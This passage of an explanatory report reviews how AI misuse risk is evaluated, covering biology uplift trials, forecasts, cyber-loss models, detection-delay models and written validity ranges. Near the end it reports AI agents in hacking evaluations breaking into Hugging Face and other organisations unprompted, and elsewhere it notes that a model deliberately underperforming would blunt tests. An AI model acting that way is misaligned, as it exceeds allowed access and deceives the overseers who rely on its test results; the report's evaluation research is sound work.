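The ratio of success rates remains uncertain, but the trial is more informative about the difference between them. A standard calculation from the same counts gives a 95% interval of about −10 to +7 percentage points. This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable an extra tenth of such beginners to complete the sequence in eight weeks. That limit is useful to an official worried about a large jump in the number of capable people.

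A trial measuring a more common outcome would need fewer people, but confirming the gap in success at growing cells, 55% versus 69%, would still take about 200 per group. This easier outcome is also further from what officials want to know, because someone who can grow cells may still fail at every later step.

### A much larger effect on computer-based tasks

Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, published a very different result the same month. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

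The paper's abstract calls this "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. After adjustment for differences between people and questions, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.5, which is still a large effect. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard practical questions, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Experts with internet access but no AI scored 22.2%.

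The study had many questions, but ten people without science backgrounds did most of the written tasks, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds, did coding tasks, typically one each. The alternation controls for differences in ability, but it isn't random assignment. Some participants already had experience testing models, so they may have used AI better than most beginners would. Participants doing written tasks were paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to persist with a hard question when working without AI.

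The two studies can both be right because they measured different outcomes. A user only has to copy a model's correct answer to a multiple-choice question, but a user who gets correct advice in a laboratory still has weeks of work to do, and one mistake can ruin it.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing Active Site's core sequence by 4.16, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 23%, or about 17 of the 77 people in the AI group, but only four succeeded. The trial's counts give an odds ratio of 0.78 with an approximate 95% interval of 0.2 to 3.0, which barely overlaps the interval from the computer-based tasks.

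The result on one of the eight sets of problems may also have depended on what the comparison group was given. For a long virology design task, Zhang and colleagues gave participants in both conditions the scientific paper that explained the method. People without AI scored 58% and people with AI scored 53%. The researchers think that having the paper meant participants only had to read about the method, not search for it. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because some models refused to help with the task and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

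*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations for SecureBio and the research institute RAND, and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Many people had first attributed the laboratory result to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing a task and can't easily get from text. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits that explanation. But more practical skill would not have helped the participants who were given wrong advice. The reanalysis also found that advice from 2026 models was more accurate, so part of the barrier that the 2025 trial measured may already have gone.

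### What forecasters expected

Before anyone outside the trial knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median predictions with the outcome. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

| | Internet only | AI and internet |
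|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median predictions of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The differences between the groups are noisy, but the virologists' predictions were furthest from the result on both numbers, perhaps because people who do such work every day forget how hard it was to learn.

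The forecasters clearly overestimated how many beginners would succeed with AI. Their overall forecast of 27% implied about 21 successes in the AI group, five times the actual number, and lies far outside the 95% interval for that group's success rate, which is about 2% to 13%. The gain they expected, 15 percentage points, was also too high. But the trial was too small to show that they were wrong about AI's proportional effect, since the risk ratio they expected, 27/12 or about 2.3, lies inside the trial's interval.

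The virologists' median estimates imply the smallest ratio, about 1.3. They overestimated the beginners the most and also expected AI to make the smallest proportional difference. They may have been close to right about that difference.

After seeing the results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that 7% of the group using AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. Even if those predictions are correct, a trial of the same size would probably not detect the improvement.

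### Models, users and comparisons that change

The AI models used in an uplift trial can change during the study, whereas a drug trial gives every patient the same pill from start to finish. Active Site's participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through, because both came out during the study. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, and several described this problem. A company may also change a model without announcing it. In one cybersecurity study, a model that had run code on request began to refuse more requests while the researchers were still designing the experiment.

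If the model changes for the whole AI group at once, the comparison is still fair, since the other group still has no AI. But the result then reflects the effect of several weeks of access to changing models instead of the effect of one model. If the change reaches only some participants, or if participants join the study at different times, the researchers can no longer say what the treatment was. Several interviewees wanted companies to keep a fixed version of the model available until a study ends.

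The comparison group is harder to keep constant. By 2025, search engines had begun to put AI answers above their results, so "the internet without AI" was already an artificial condition. Comparing against it still measures the total effect of AI, but someone deciding whether to release a new model may care more about what that model adds to the ones people already have.

Each comparison can mislead if used alone. If each year's new models multiply the success rate by 1.2, a trial that compares them only with the previous year's models will never find anything alarming, even though the rate grows by a factor of about 2.5 in five years. Paskov and colleagues report that one interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. A trial with three groups (no AI, last year's models and the newest models) would measure both effects but require more participants.

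A trial's result can also go out of date because people's skill with AI changes, even if the company never changes the model. An interviewee at an AI company expected little uplift in someone who had never used such tools, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Researchers can measure participants' skill with AI beforehand and balance it between the groups, but beginners tested in 2025 still won't have the habits that beginners will have in 2027.

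Participants assigned to work without AI may also use it secretly, which makes uplift look smaller. In Active Site's exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested an amnesty at the end of a study, so that participants can admit to cheating without losing their pay.

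*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) presents 33 guidelines that draw on much of this experience. Under these guidelines, researchers should keep the model version fixed, monitor whether participants follow the rules, and state the people, tasks, setting and AI system to which the result applies. That statement is close to a validity range. Researchers should also say what further evidence a broader claim would need.

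The guidelines also set a strict threshold of p = 0.005 for new causal claims, because many published findings do not replicate. With that threshold and a two-sided test, detecting the doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 540 people per group instead of 320. In a study of dangerous skills, a false alarm and a missed effect have very different consequences, so I would want the study to report the estimate and its interval whatever the p-value, as the guidelines also recommend.

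### Whether trials understate or overstate uplift

Trials may understate what AI can do, mainly because people use it badly. When Zhang and colleagues tested the best model alone on a set of molecular biology questions, it scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, even though a model can comment on a photograph of an experiment.

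It isn't clear how much participants would have gained in the laboratory from using AI better. Those who used it more did not succeed significantly more often at growing cells, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit. A determined person could also work for longer than eight weeks and study in the evenings, which the trial's rules did not allow. Researchers have to choose one route to a goal for each trial, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that finding no uplift on that route doesn't show whether AI would help on untested routes.

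Other features could make trials overstate what beginners achieve. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to combine them into a complete project. These conditions probably raised success rates in both groups, so their effect on uplift is less clear. Removing the safety classifiers affected only the AI group. The results are therefore a poor guide to how much the public versions would have helped the same people, but a better guide to the information the models could provide.

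Restrictions on the internet group could inflate uplift. Participants could read online forums but could not post questions or email anyone. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes allowing all such tools in both groups, so that only access to AI differs. That change would shrink uplift if advice from strangers is a good substitute for advice from a model. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who expect AI to help may try harder when they have it.

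Active Site's trial seems a fair test, apart from its size, of how much ordinary beginners gained from chatbots in mid-2025. Its estimate is probably too low for a skilled and persistent user of the best models of late 2026, since both the models and people's familiarity with them have improved. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

### Trials with experts

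The critique mainly objects that Active Site chose the wrong people. It argues that experts will benefit from a better model before beginners do, because experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. Uplift in beginners would then be a late warning. A commenter replied that beginners vastly outnumber experts, so even a small chance of success among them could be important. Both arguments support running trials with each group rather than assuming that a result from one applies to the other.

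The existing studies of experts mostly concern written plans. In 2024, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, some in each group with GPT-4 and some without. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the direction fits the critique's argument. In tests that Anthropic reported in 2026, people with doctorates in biology scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. None of their plans was fully workable.

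No published trial seems to have measured uplift in hands-on laboratory work for experts, or for anyone using 2026 models. Experts are expensive to recruit, and their skills vary so much that random assignment may leave one group much stronger than the other.

The critique recommends a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with AI and a similar task without it, half of them in each order. This removes most of the variation between people. If ρ is the correlation between the same person's results on the two tasks, then

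crossover participants / ordinary trial participants = (1 − ρ) / 2

With ρ at 0.6, a crossover with 20 experts is as precise as an ordinary trial with 100. The calculation assumes a continuous outcome, such as working time, and no carry-over from one task to the next. Carry-over is a serious risk, because an expert who learns a technique from a model in the first task can still use it in the second. The two tasks also have to be equally hard, or researchers have to vary which task each expert does with AI.

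### Regular trials to recalibrate faster tests

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. One of its researchers, writing for METR, compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, which puts the trial within the usual price range of leading benchmarks. Reusing a benchmark on the next model is much cheaper than repeating a trial, but the researcher points out that models have beaten most biology benchmarks within months, after which a high score no longer helps to rule out a risk.

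According to the post, staff is a tighter constraint than money. The trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. A company usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so it can't wait for an eight-week experiment each time.

The proposal is to run trials on a separate schedule, perhaps twice a year, and use them to check the faster tests. Suppose beginners in the next trial succeed much more often with one of two models. Evaluators would look for benchmarks on which that model also scores higher, then use those benchmarks to judge models released before the following trial. The Los Alamos researchers similarly suggested using a few rigorous laboratory studies to supply the material for cheaper tests.

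The calibration would be rough for years because each model supplies only one data point, as in METR's comparison of coding scores and maintainers' verdicts. Two trials a year with two models each would give 12 points after three years. If those points showed a correlation of 0.8 between benchmark scores and uplift, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.42 to 0.94, even if each trial measured uplift without error.

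Realistic trials would also have to be larger. At Active Site's average of about $12,400 per participant, two groups of 320 would cost nearly $8 million. The actual cost should be lower because, according to the METR post, most costs are fixed and adding another model is straightforward. Measuring intermediate steps would save more money, provided later trials confirm that people who get further in eight weeks are also more likely to finish.

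The schedule also works only if a company can respond when a trial shows more uplift than the benchmarks suggested. A company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards, but it can't do that once people have downloaded the model's weights. The post therefore limits the proposal to releases that companies can at least partly reverse, and to cases where a few months of extra risk would be tolerable. It also advises companies to build their safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because the filters for dangerous biology requests took months to develop.

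## What can be learned when the harm is almost never observed

Companies run evaluations for catastrophic misuse to predict whether attackers will cause a mass-casualty disaster with a model's help. There is no known case of this, and no researcher could ethically arrange one, so researchers can't count outcomes the way Active Site counted how many beginners grew cells or assembled DNA.

Insurers can check a flood risk model against flood records. Nobody can do the same for AI catastrophes, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Even near misses are poorly documented. Validating a risk model requires observing the outcomes that the model is meant to help prevent.

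### What two quiet years show

Suppose one analyst expects 0.05 AI-assisted disasters a year (one every 20 years) and another expects 0.005 (one every 200). If disasters occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). Two years without a disaster are therefore slightly more likely if the second analyst is right:

e^(−0.005 × 2) / e^(−0.05 × 2) = e^0.09 ≈ 1.09

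After two years without a disaster, someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would put 52% on the lower one. It would take 51 such years to favour the lower rate by a factor of 10, whereas a single disaster within the two years would favour the higher rate by a factor of about 9. By the rule of three, two years without a disaster exclude only rates above about 1.5 a year.

A lack of reports is better evidence about common events than about rare ones. If the two rates were 5 and 0.5 a year, two years without an event would be about 8,000 times as likely under the lower rate. A lack of reports can therefore count against the claim that a model has already caused a wave of attacks, provided someone would have noticed them.

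The calculation also assumes that the rate of harm stays constant, although companies keep releasing stronger models. Two years without observed harm mostly reflect what people could do with models that are now out of date.

### Safeguards, concealment and missing records

Safeguards prevent some of the outcomes that would validate a test, and can make a dangerous model look safer than a weak one. For example, attackers might succeed 10 times a year with a weak model and 100 times with a strong one if neither had safeguards. Suppose the strong model scores high on a hacking test, so its developer adds filters that stop 95% of the attacks that would have succeeded, while the weak model has no filters. Observers then see 10 successes with the weak model and 5 with the strong one, and might conclude that a high score predicts less harm.

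Medical researchers call this confounding by indication, because doctors give a treatment to the patients who seem to need it. An evaluator can reduce the problem by studying models whose weights anyone can download, since users can remove the models' safeguards. But the weights of the best models are often not available to download.

Attackers also have good reason to hide their use of AI. Jackson and colleagues note that databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI was involved, even when other sources confirm it. As criminals come to use AI routinely, attacks carried out without it will also become harder to find, so researchers will have no baseline for measuring uplift outside their own trials.

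The cases that become public are a biased sample. Attackers mostly reveal their successes, while victims can report only the attacks they detect, and some victims keep quiet to protect their reputation. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. The figures differ partly because the FBI serves one country and the global estimate includes spending on defence, but the reported losses are clearly incomplete.

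Together, these obstacles make the absence of recorded cases even less informative. People would notice a catastrophe but might miss AI's part in it. If safeguards stop 90% of the disasters in the earlier example, and investigators recognise AI's role in half of the rest, the two analysts should expect 0.0025 and 0.00025 recorded cases a year. Two years without a recorded case would then be only 1.0045 times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one.

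### Checking one step at a time

Researchers can divide the path to a disaster into steps and test the ones they can observe safely. Jackson and colleagues call this partial validation. The laboratory trial with beginners tested a few such steps, and a company that sends fake phishing emails to its own staff tests another.

Researchers often test steps that don't decide the outcome. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. They find that existing tests mostly cover planning and part of one later stage, while the stages with the most serious potential consequences have no agreed tests. If an attacker has to complete every stage, a lot of help with planning may barely change the chance of success, because the physical stages are still very hard.

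That reasoning is too reassuring when an attacker has more than one route. If two independent routes through a stage each work 10% of the time, an attacker who can try both succeeds 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²), so a test of only one route would understate the risk.

People who succeed at one step also tend to succeed at others. Suppose a tenth of attackers are skilled and complete each of five steps 90% of the time, while the rest complete each step 10% of the time. A researcher who tested each step on a new random group would measure an 18% success rate every time. Multiplying the five rates gives about 0.02%, but the true rate of completing all five steps is about 5.9%, some 300 times higher, because nearly all the successes come from the skilled tenth. The five measurements are correct, but the researcher should have measured how often people who had completed all the earlier steps went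 on to complete the next.

Researchers can watch a whole sequence of steps by using a harmless analogue task, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one or a simulated network in place of a company's. But making a task safe may also remove obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as having to stay hidden. Evaluators can sometimes check for this in hacking, because some real attacks become public, but in biology they have almost nothing to compare the analogue with.

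### How errors build up

Once analysts have an estimate for each step, they usually multiply the estimates to get an overall probability. Suppose there are five steps and each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the uncertainty of the product is

√5 × ln 3 ≈ 2.46

and e^2.46 is about 12. A best estimate of 1 in 10,000 could then mean anything from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 830.

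The errors may not be independent, since an expert who overestimates AI at one step will probably overestimate it at the others. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the factor rises from 12 to about 70, and if they are perfectly correlated, it rises to 3⁵, or 243. Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models assume independent parameters, and that this assumption is rarely justified. Estimating the correlations is a lot of work, because five parameters have 10 pairs and ten parameters have 45.

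Adding detail to a risk model can make its estimate look more precise while making it less reliable. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. Two models may produce very different estimates of annual losses but show that the same safeguard would help most, and that may be all a decision-maker needs to know.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) also uses multiplication to estimate deployment risk, weighting benchmark failure rates by how common each kind of harmful request is in real use. This works for everyday harms, but for catastrophic misuse, the frequency of serious attempts is one of the main unknowns.

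### From benchmark scores to estimated losses

The most detailed published attempt to link scores with harm is about hacking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind they estimated

annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

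The researchers started with baseline models in which AI gives attackers no significant help. They based these on historical data and case studies, and one cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. They then estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular benchmark task. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws.

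The link between scores and losses is based entirely on expert judgement. Murray and colleagues say that no objectively verifiable data connect a benchmark score to a change in any of the four quantities. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, a plausible range and a level of confidence, then revised these answers after discussing them with the others. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had piloted the approach on a single step, malware creation.

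The nine experts gave estimates for only one kind of attack, ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight kinds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced estimates while playing five invented experts, and one human expert checked those estimates for implausible values.

On the ransomware model, where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, and the human experts estimated a larger total increase in risk, in some cases more than ten times larger. Agreement between the two groups would not have shown that either was right. The forecasters who predicted the results of the biology trial agreed with one another fairly well, but they overestimated how many beginners would succeed.

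The human experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. The correlation between that distance and the width of the range averaged only 0.38 across the experts, and for one expert it was 0.08.

In the model, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine kinds of attack. The apparent decreases in the other two arose partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded some of its most extreme values. Murray and colleagues left out safeguards and new defences. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and published them so that experts could see where they disagree.

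Anterola and colleagues built a similar model in July 2026 and used AISI's simulated network attack as an input. Assuming that defenders gain nothing from AI, they estimated that public access to an AI model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to cybercrime losses. About $50 billion of that came from simple attacks such as phishing, where they think defenders' use of AI is most advanced. Excluding those attacks would still leave about $18 billion.

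The researchers' firmest conclusion is that the added losses would exceed $1 billion a year, their reference point for severe harm. This holds across the whole range for the cost of cybercrime, but most of the other inputs are their own assumptions. If the $68 billion estimate were 12 times too high, about $5.7 billion would remain, but if it were 70 times too high, the losses would fall below $1 billion. The conclusion therefore depends on how correlated the errors in those assumptions are, which nobody has measured. For biology, the same researchers found the evidence too limited to propose any numerical threshold.

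### Simulated attacks and real ones

Hacking is the only kind of catastrophic misuse for which there are useful outcome data. According to Anterola and colleagues, the best models completed an average of 11 steps of AISI's 32-step attack test, The Last Ones, in November 2025 and 22 in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the whole attack in ten attempts, while Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten in a later test. They report two successes for GPT-5.5, though AISI reported three in its May 2026 post.

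Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. Six successes are compatible with a rate from 26% to 88%, and zero successes are compatible with a rate of up to 31%. Anterola and colleagues propose that companies add safeguards once the lower end of this interval is above zero, so that a single lucky attempt doesn't trigger them. But with the method they chose for calculating the interval, one success always puts the lower end above zero.

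The simulation also differs from a real attack. Every model starts with the same way into the network, so the results don't show how well it would find one itself. AISI has cautioned that its simulated networks lack the active defenders and defensive tools found in many real networks, and that setting off alarms carries no penalty for the model. Six successes in ten therefore support the claim that Mythos Preview can take over a weakly defended network of this kind, but they don't show how often it would succeed against a bank.

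Companies' reports of misuse show that a low score can also mislead. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for a state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded with a few. Claude did most of the work, but people chose the targets and made the main decisions. Claude Opus 4.5, released the same month, did not complete AISI's simulation in any of 15 attempts. A model that can't finish a long attack alone can still be useful to people who choose easier targets and help when it gets stuck.

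The incidents of 2026 are a different kind of evidence, because the AI systems broke into real organisations without an attacker asking them to. In July, agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

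These events are stronger evidence than a simulation could provide that such agents can break into some real systems. But they are weak evidence about misuse by the public, because companies often run hacking evaluations with safeguards off. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), which reviews research and incidents, describes one such evaluation, run without the filters used in released products.

The incidents don't provide a success rate either. METR's investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they exchanged messages and worked together, so this was one event and not 700 independent ones. To calculate a rate, researchers would also need to know how many evaluations gave agents a similar opportunity and ended without a breach. Similarly, companies' misuse reports don't show how many attackers failed or went undetected. *Cyber-Capable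 AI Agents* warns that the various measures of hacking ability don't form a common scale and can't be used to estimate how often real incidents will occur.

The hacking evidence at least shows that some tests underestimate risk. Real break-ins occurred when leading models were still scoring zero on the full simulation, so the fact that no model could complete the attack did not mean that no attacker would benefit.

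### How late a test may notice a danger

When no real disaster has occurred, safety officials rely on tests for warning. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how late that warning may come.

They assume that danger lies on a single scale and that evaluators can order their tests along it. A test never detects a level of danger that the AI system hasn't reached, so there are no false alarms, but it may miss a level that the system has reached. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level they detect, so it can be too low but never too high.

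Let k be the sensitivity of the tests, meaning the rate at which they detect danger per unit of the scale. If k is constant, the chance of noticing that a system is d units past a threshold is

1 − e^(−kd)

Just past the threshold, this chance is close to zero no matter how good the tests are. It rises as the system becomes more dangerous, and the average delay is about 1/k units.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10 and a threshold at 5. The results below are for good tests with a sensitivity of 2 and weak tests with a sensitivity of 0.5. The last two rows show what happens if evaluators run out of money for harder tests and sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6.

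| Tests | Average delay when noticed (units) | Chance of never noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Good throughout | 0.5 | almost 0% |
| Weak throughout | 1.5 | 8% |
| Good up to level 6 | just under 0.5 | 9% |
| Weak up to level 6 | 1.27 | 41% |

If danger increased by one unit every six months, warnings from the weak tests would come about nine months late on average. The delay in the last row is shorter than in the second only because the average leaves out the 41% of cases in which evaluators never notice. An official who judged a testing programme by how quickly it had raised past alarms could likewise overlook the cases it missed.

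In the same model, a test that finds nothing is stronger evidence that a system is below the threshold when the test is good. Suppose an official thinks a new system is equally likely to be below the threshold or two units above it. If weak tests find nothing, the chance that it is above the threshold falls from 50% to 27%. If good tests find nothing, it falls to about 2%. One thorough round of testing can therefore change an official's view a great deal, whereas two years without a disaster hardly changed the odds that one analyst was right rather than the other.

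This depends on knowing k, which Bova and colleagues could not work out for real evaluations, so the delays in the table are illustrations rather than forecasts. They looked at published tests by METR and Apollo Research and concluded that their model's strong assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real dangers don't fall on one scale, and an AI model that deliberately underperforms would lower a test's sensitivity where it matters most.

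Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the testing budget between tests for dangers close to what current models can do and tests around the threshold. If evaluators run only the first kind, a sudden jump can take a model past everything they can detect. If they test only around the threshold, they can't see models approaching it and have less time to prepare. Bova and colleagues also argue that competition makes delays longer, because a company that wants to release its model first has less time to build difficult tests.

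### Precaution in action and restraint in claims

Barnett and Thiergart think weak evidence is a reason to act early. A model could go from completing no part of a dangerous task to completing all of it between one round of tests and the next, so companies might not see the warning signs they hope for, such as a model completing only part of the task. Barnett and Thiergart think an evaluation can show the latest moment at which a company has to act, but that waiting until then is dangerous. They worry most about AI systems that pursue their own goals, because such a system could cause harm during training, before anyone has decided whether to release it.

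Other researchers see weak evidence as a reason to claim less. Murray and colleagues offer their loss estimates as a starting point for criticism, not a forecast. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) cites research suggesting that capability tests can overestimate or misjudge risk because they don't account for whether AI makes a crime cheaper, easier to take up or possible on a larger scale. For example, a model that can write a convincing scam email is of little help to a criminal if writing the email wasn't the difficult part.

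The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about what to do and the other about what to say. Anterola and colleagues describe cases in which companies followed both. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help novices create biological threats, but applied the safeguards for that level of capability. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4.

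The two analysts' disagreement can change the decision when a safeguard is expensive. If each disaster would cost $100 billion, a safeguard that halves the risk would prevent expected losses of $2.5 billion a year at the higher rate of 0.05 disasters a year, and $250 million at the lower rate of 0.005. If the safeguard costs $100 million a year, it is worth having whichever analyst is right. If it costs $1 billion a year, it is worth having only at the higher rate.

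Supporters of precaution would object that some disasters are irreversible and that $100 billion may be far too low. Those who favour fewer restrictions could answer that almost any measure looks worthwhile if the assumed loss is large enough, and that restrictions also do harm. For example, restricting a model that can find flaws in software could also hinder the people who repair them.

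## Writing, checking and withdrawing a stated range

When evidence is weak, officials who act early and researchers who limit their claims both need a written record of what a result supports. An evaluator can write one in the form "under conditions C, claim Q holds with error at most e, based on evidence E". The evaluator then adds an expiry date and the observations that would justify withdrawing the claim sooner, so that the record stays usable after publication.

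### A complete statement for one result

Suppose a model called K scores 55% on a suite of 400 coding tasks. The model, the suite and all the figures in the table are invented.

| Entry | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | K resolves 55% of issues like those in the suite, judged by the projects' own tests | Data |
| Task population | Recent issues in active open-source Python and Java projects with automatic tests; the suite has 10 issues from each of 40 randomly chosen projects | Data for the sampling, judgement for the boundary |
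| Model | The version of 1 September 2026, served by its developer, with safeguards on | Data |
| Harness and budget | A public harness, one attempt per issue, 10 million tokens | Data |
| Users | None; the harness passes on each issue unedited | Data |
| Setting | An isolated copy of the project, with no internet access and no reviewer | Data |
| Error | 6 points either way at 95% confidence | Data |
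| Extension to accepted code | Maintainers would accept patches for about 33% of issues (27% to 39%) | Data, plus one assumption |
| Extension to private code | Probably below 55%; K resolved 24 of 60 issues at two companies | Mostly judgement |
| Known exclusions | Design work, vague requests, projects without tests, other languages, other versions of K, misuse | Judgement |
| Expiry | 1 March 2027 | Judgement |
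| Withdrawal | In a quarterly check on 100 new issues, K resolves 43 or fewer, or 67 or more; or an audit finds faults in over 5% of the tasks | Data for the check, judgement for the audit |

The error allows for clustering by project. With ten issues per project and a correlation of 0.05 between them, it is

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 400) × √(1 + 9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.059

To extend the result to accepted code, maintainers reviewed 120 of the 220 patches that passed the tests and accepted 72, or 60%. Multiplying the 55% pass rate by the 60% acceptance rate gives 33%, with a combined sampling error of about 6 percentage points. This calculation assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, so 33% is too low if they would accept some of those patches.

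There is much less evidence on private code. K resolved 24 of the 60 issues (40%), but these came from only two companies, too few to show how much results vary between companies. The evaluator therefore reports the raw count and whether K's success rate rises or falls on private code, but doesn't give a percentage for private code in general.

K had resolved 52% of the issues by 5 million tokens and 55% by 10 million, a slope of about 10 points per tenfold increase in budget. A customer who uses the same harness and budget can treat 55% as an estimate of K's success rate on such issues, but a safety official can treat it only as a lower bound on what K can do.

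Another evaluator could reasonably choose a different expiry date or define the population more narrowly. Marking those entries as judgements shows readers that they can dispute them without questioning the test data.

### What current guidance asks for

Existing guidance covers the upper half of the table well. The most detailed advice for outside evaluators is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The document advises evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, state what they have left out, and decide whether the test is meant to predict a real outcome or measure an abstract ability. They should also record the model version, provider, settings and exact code, and whether safeguards were on.

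Two companies can serve the same model with different context lengths or weight precision, so K's entry specifies that K's developer served the model. If a customer runs K through a cheaper provider, that use is outside the range until someone checks that the results match.

To avoid overstating scores, the International Network also recommends that evaluators refine their prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report results on another. It suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. For K, reserving 100 of the 400 tasks for the final test would widen the error from 6 points to about 10. An evaluator who wants both careful elicitation and a narrow error therefore needs a larger suite. K's evaluator avoided this trade-off by using a public harness without tuning it.

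The network's advice does not cover how to interpret results, so it does not address the lower half of the table. It also excludes tests of agents, such as K's, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

The US standards agency, NIST, covers more of the process. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft, AI 800-2, which NIST released for comment in January 2026 and which includes a section on analysing and reporting results. The comment period closed in March, but the network's July document still linked to the draft. Princeton University researchers say the draft focuses on measuring capabilities, and they want NIST to make reliability an explicit objective as well. K's statement would fall short by that standard because, with one attempt per issue, it can't show whether K solves the same 55% of issues every time.

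A second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026), focuses more on deployment. It sets out a four-stage method that an organisation can use to design tests around its own goals. A company thinking of buying K could use such a method to gather evidence about its own code, where K's statement is weakest. The draft was open for comment until 6 October 2026.

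RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) organises its advice around internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, from test design to documentation. An earlier RAND working paper, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), suggested that evaluators record external validity by documenting how the test environment matches real conditions and how it differs from them.

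### The EU Code's version of a range

The EU's Code of Practice contains a similar provision and comes closest to requiring a full range. Its safety rules apply to general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, such as help with large-scale cyberattacks. Companies that sign the Code must show that their evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It defines external validity as calibration good enough for results to serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test.

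The Code's examples of how to show this are weaker than its definition. A company may document the test environment, how diverse it is and how it differs from the real world. That record might show that a simulated network had no defenders, but not how much defenders would lower the model's success rate. K's reviewed patches are better evidence of calibration because they measure the gap between passing tests and acceptance.

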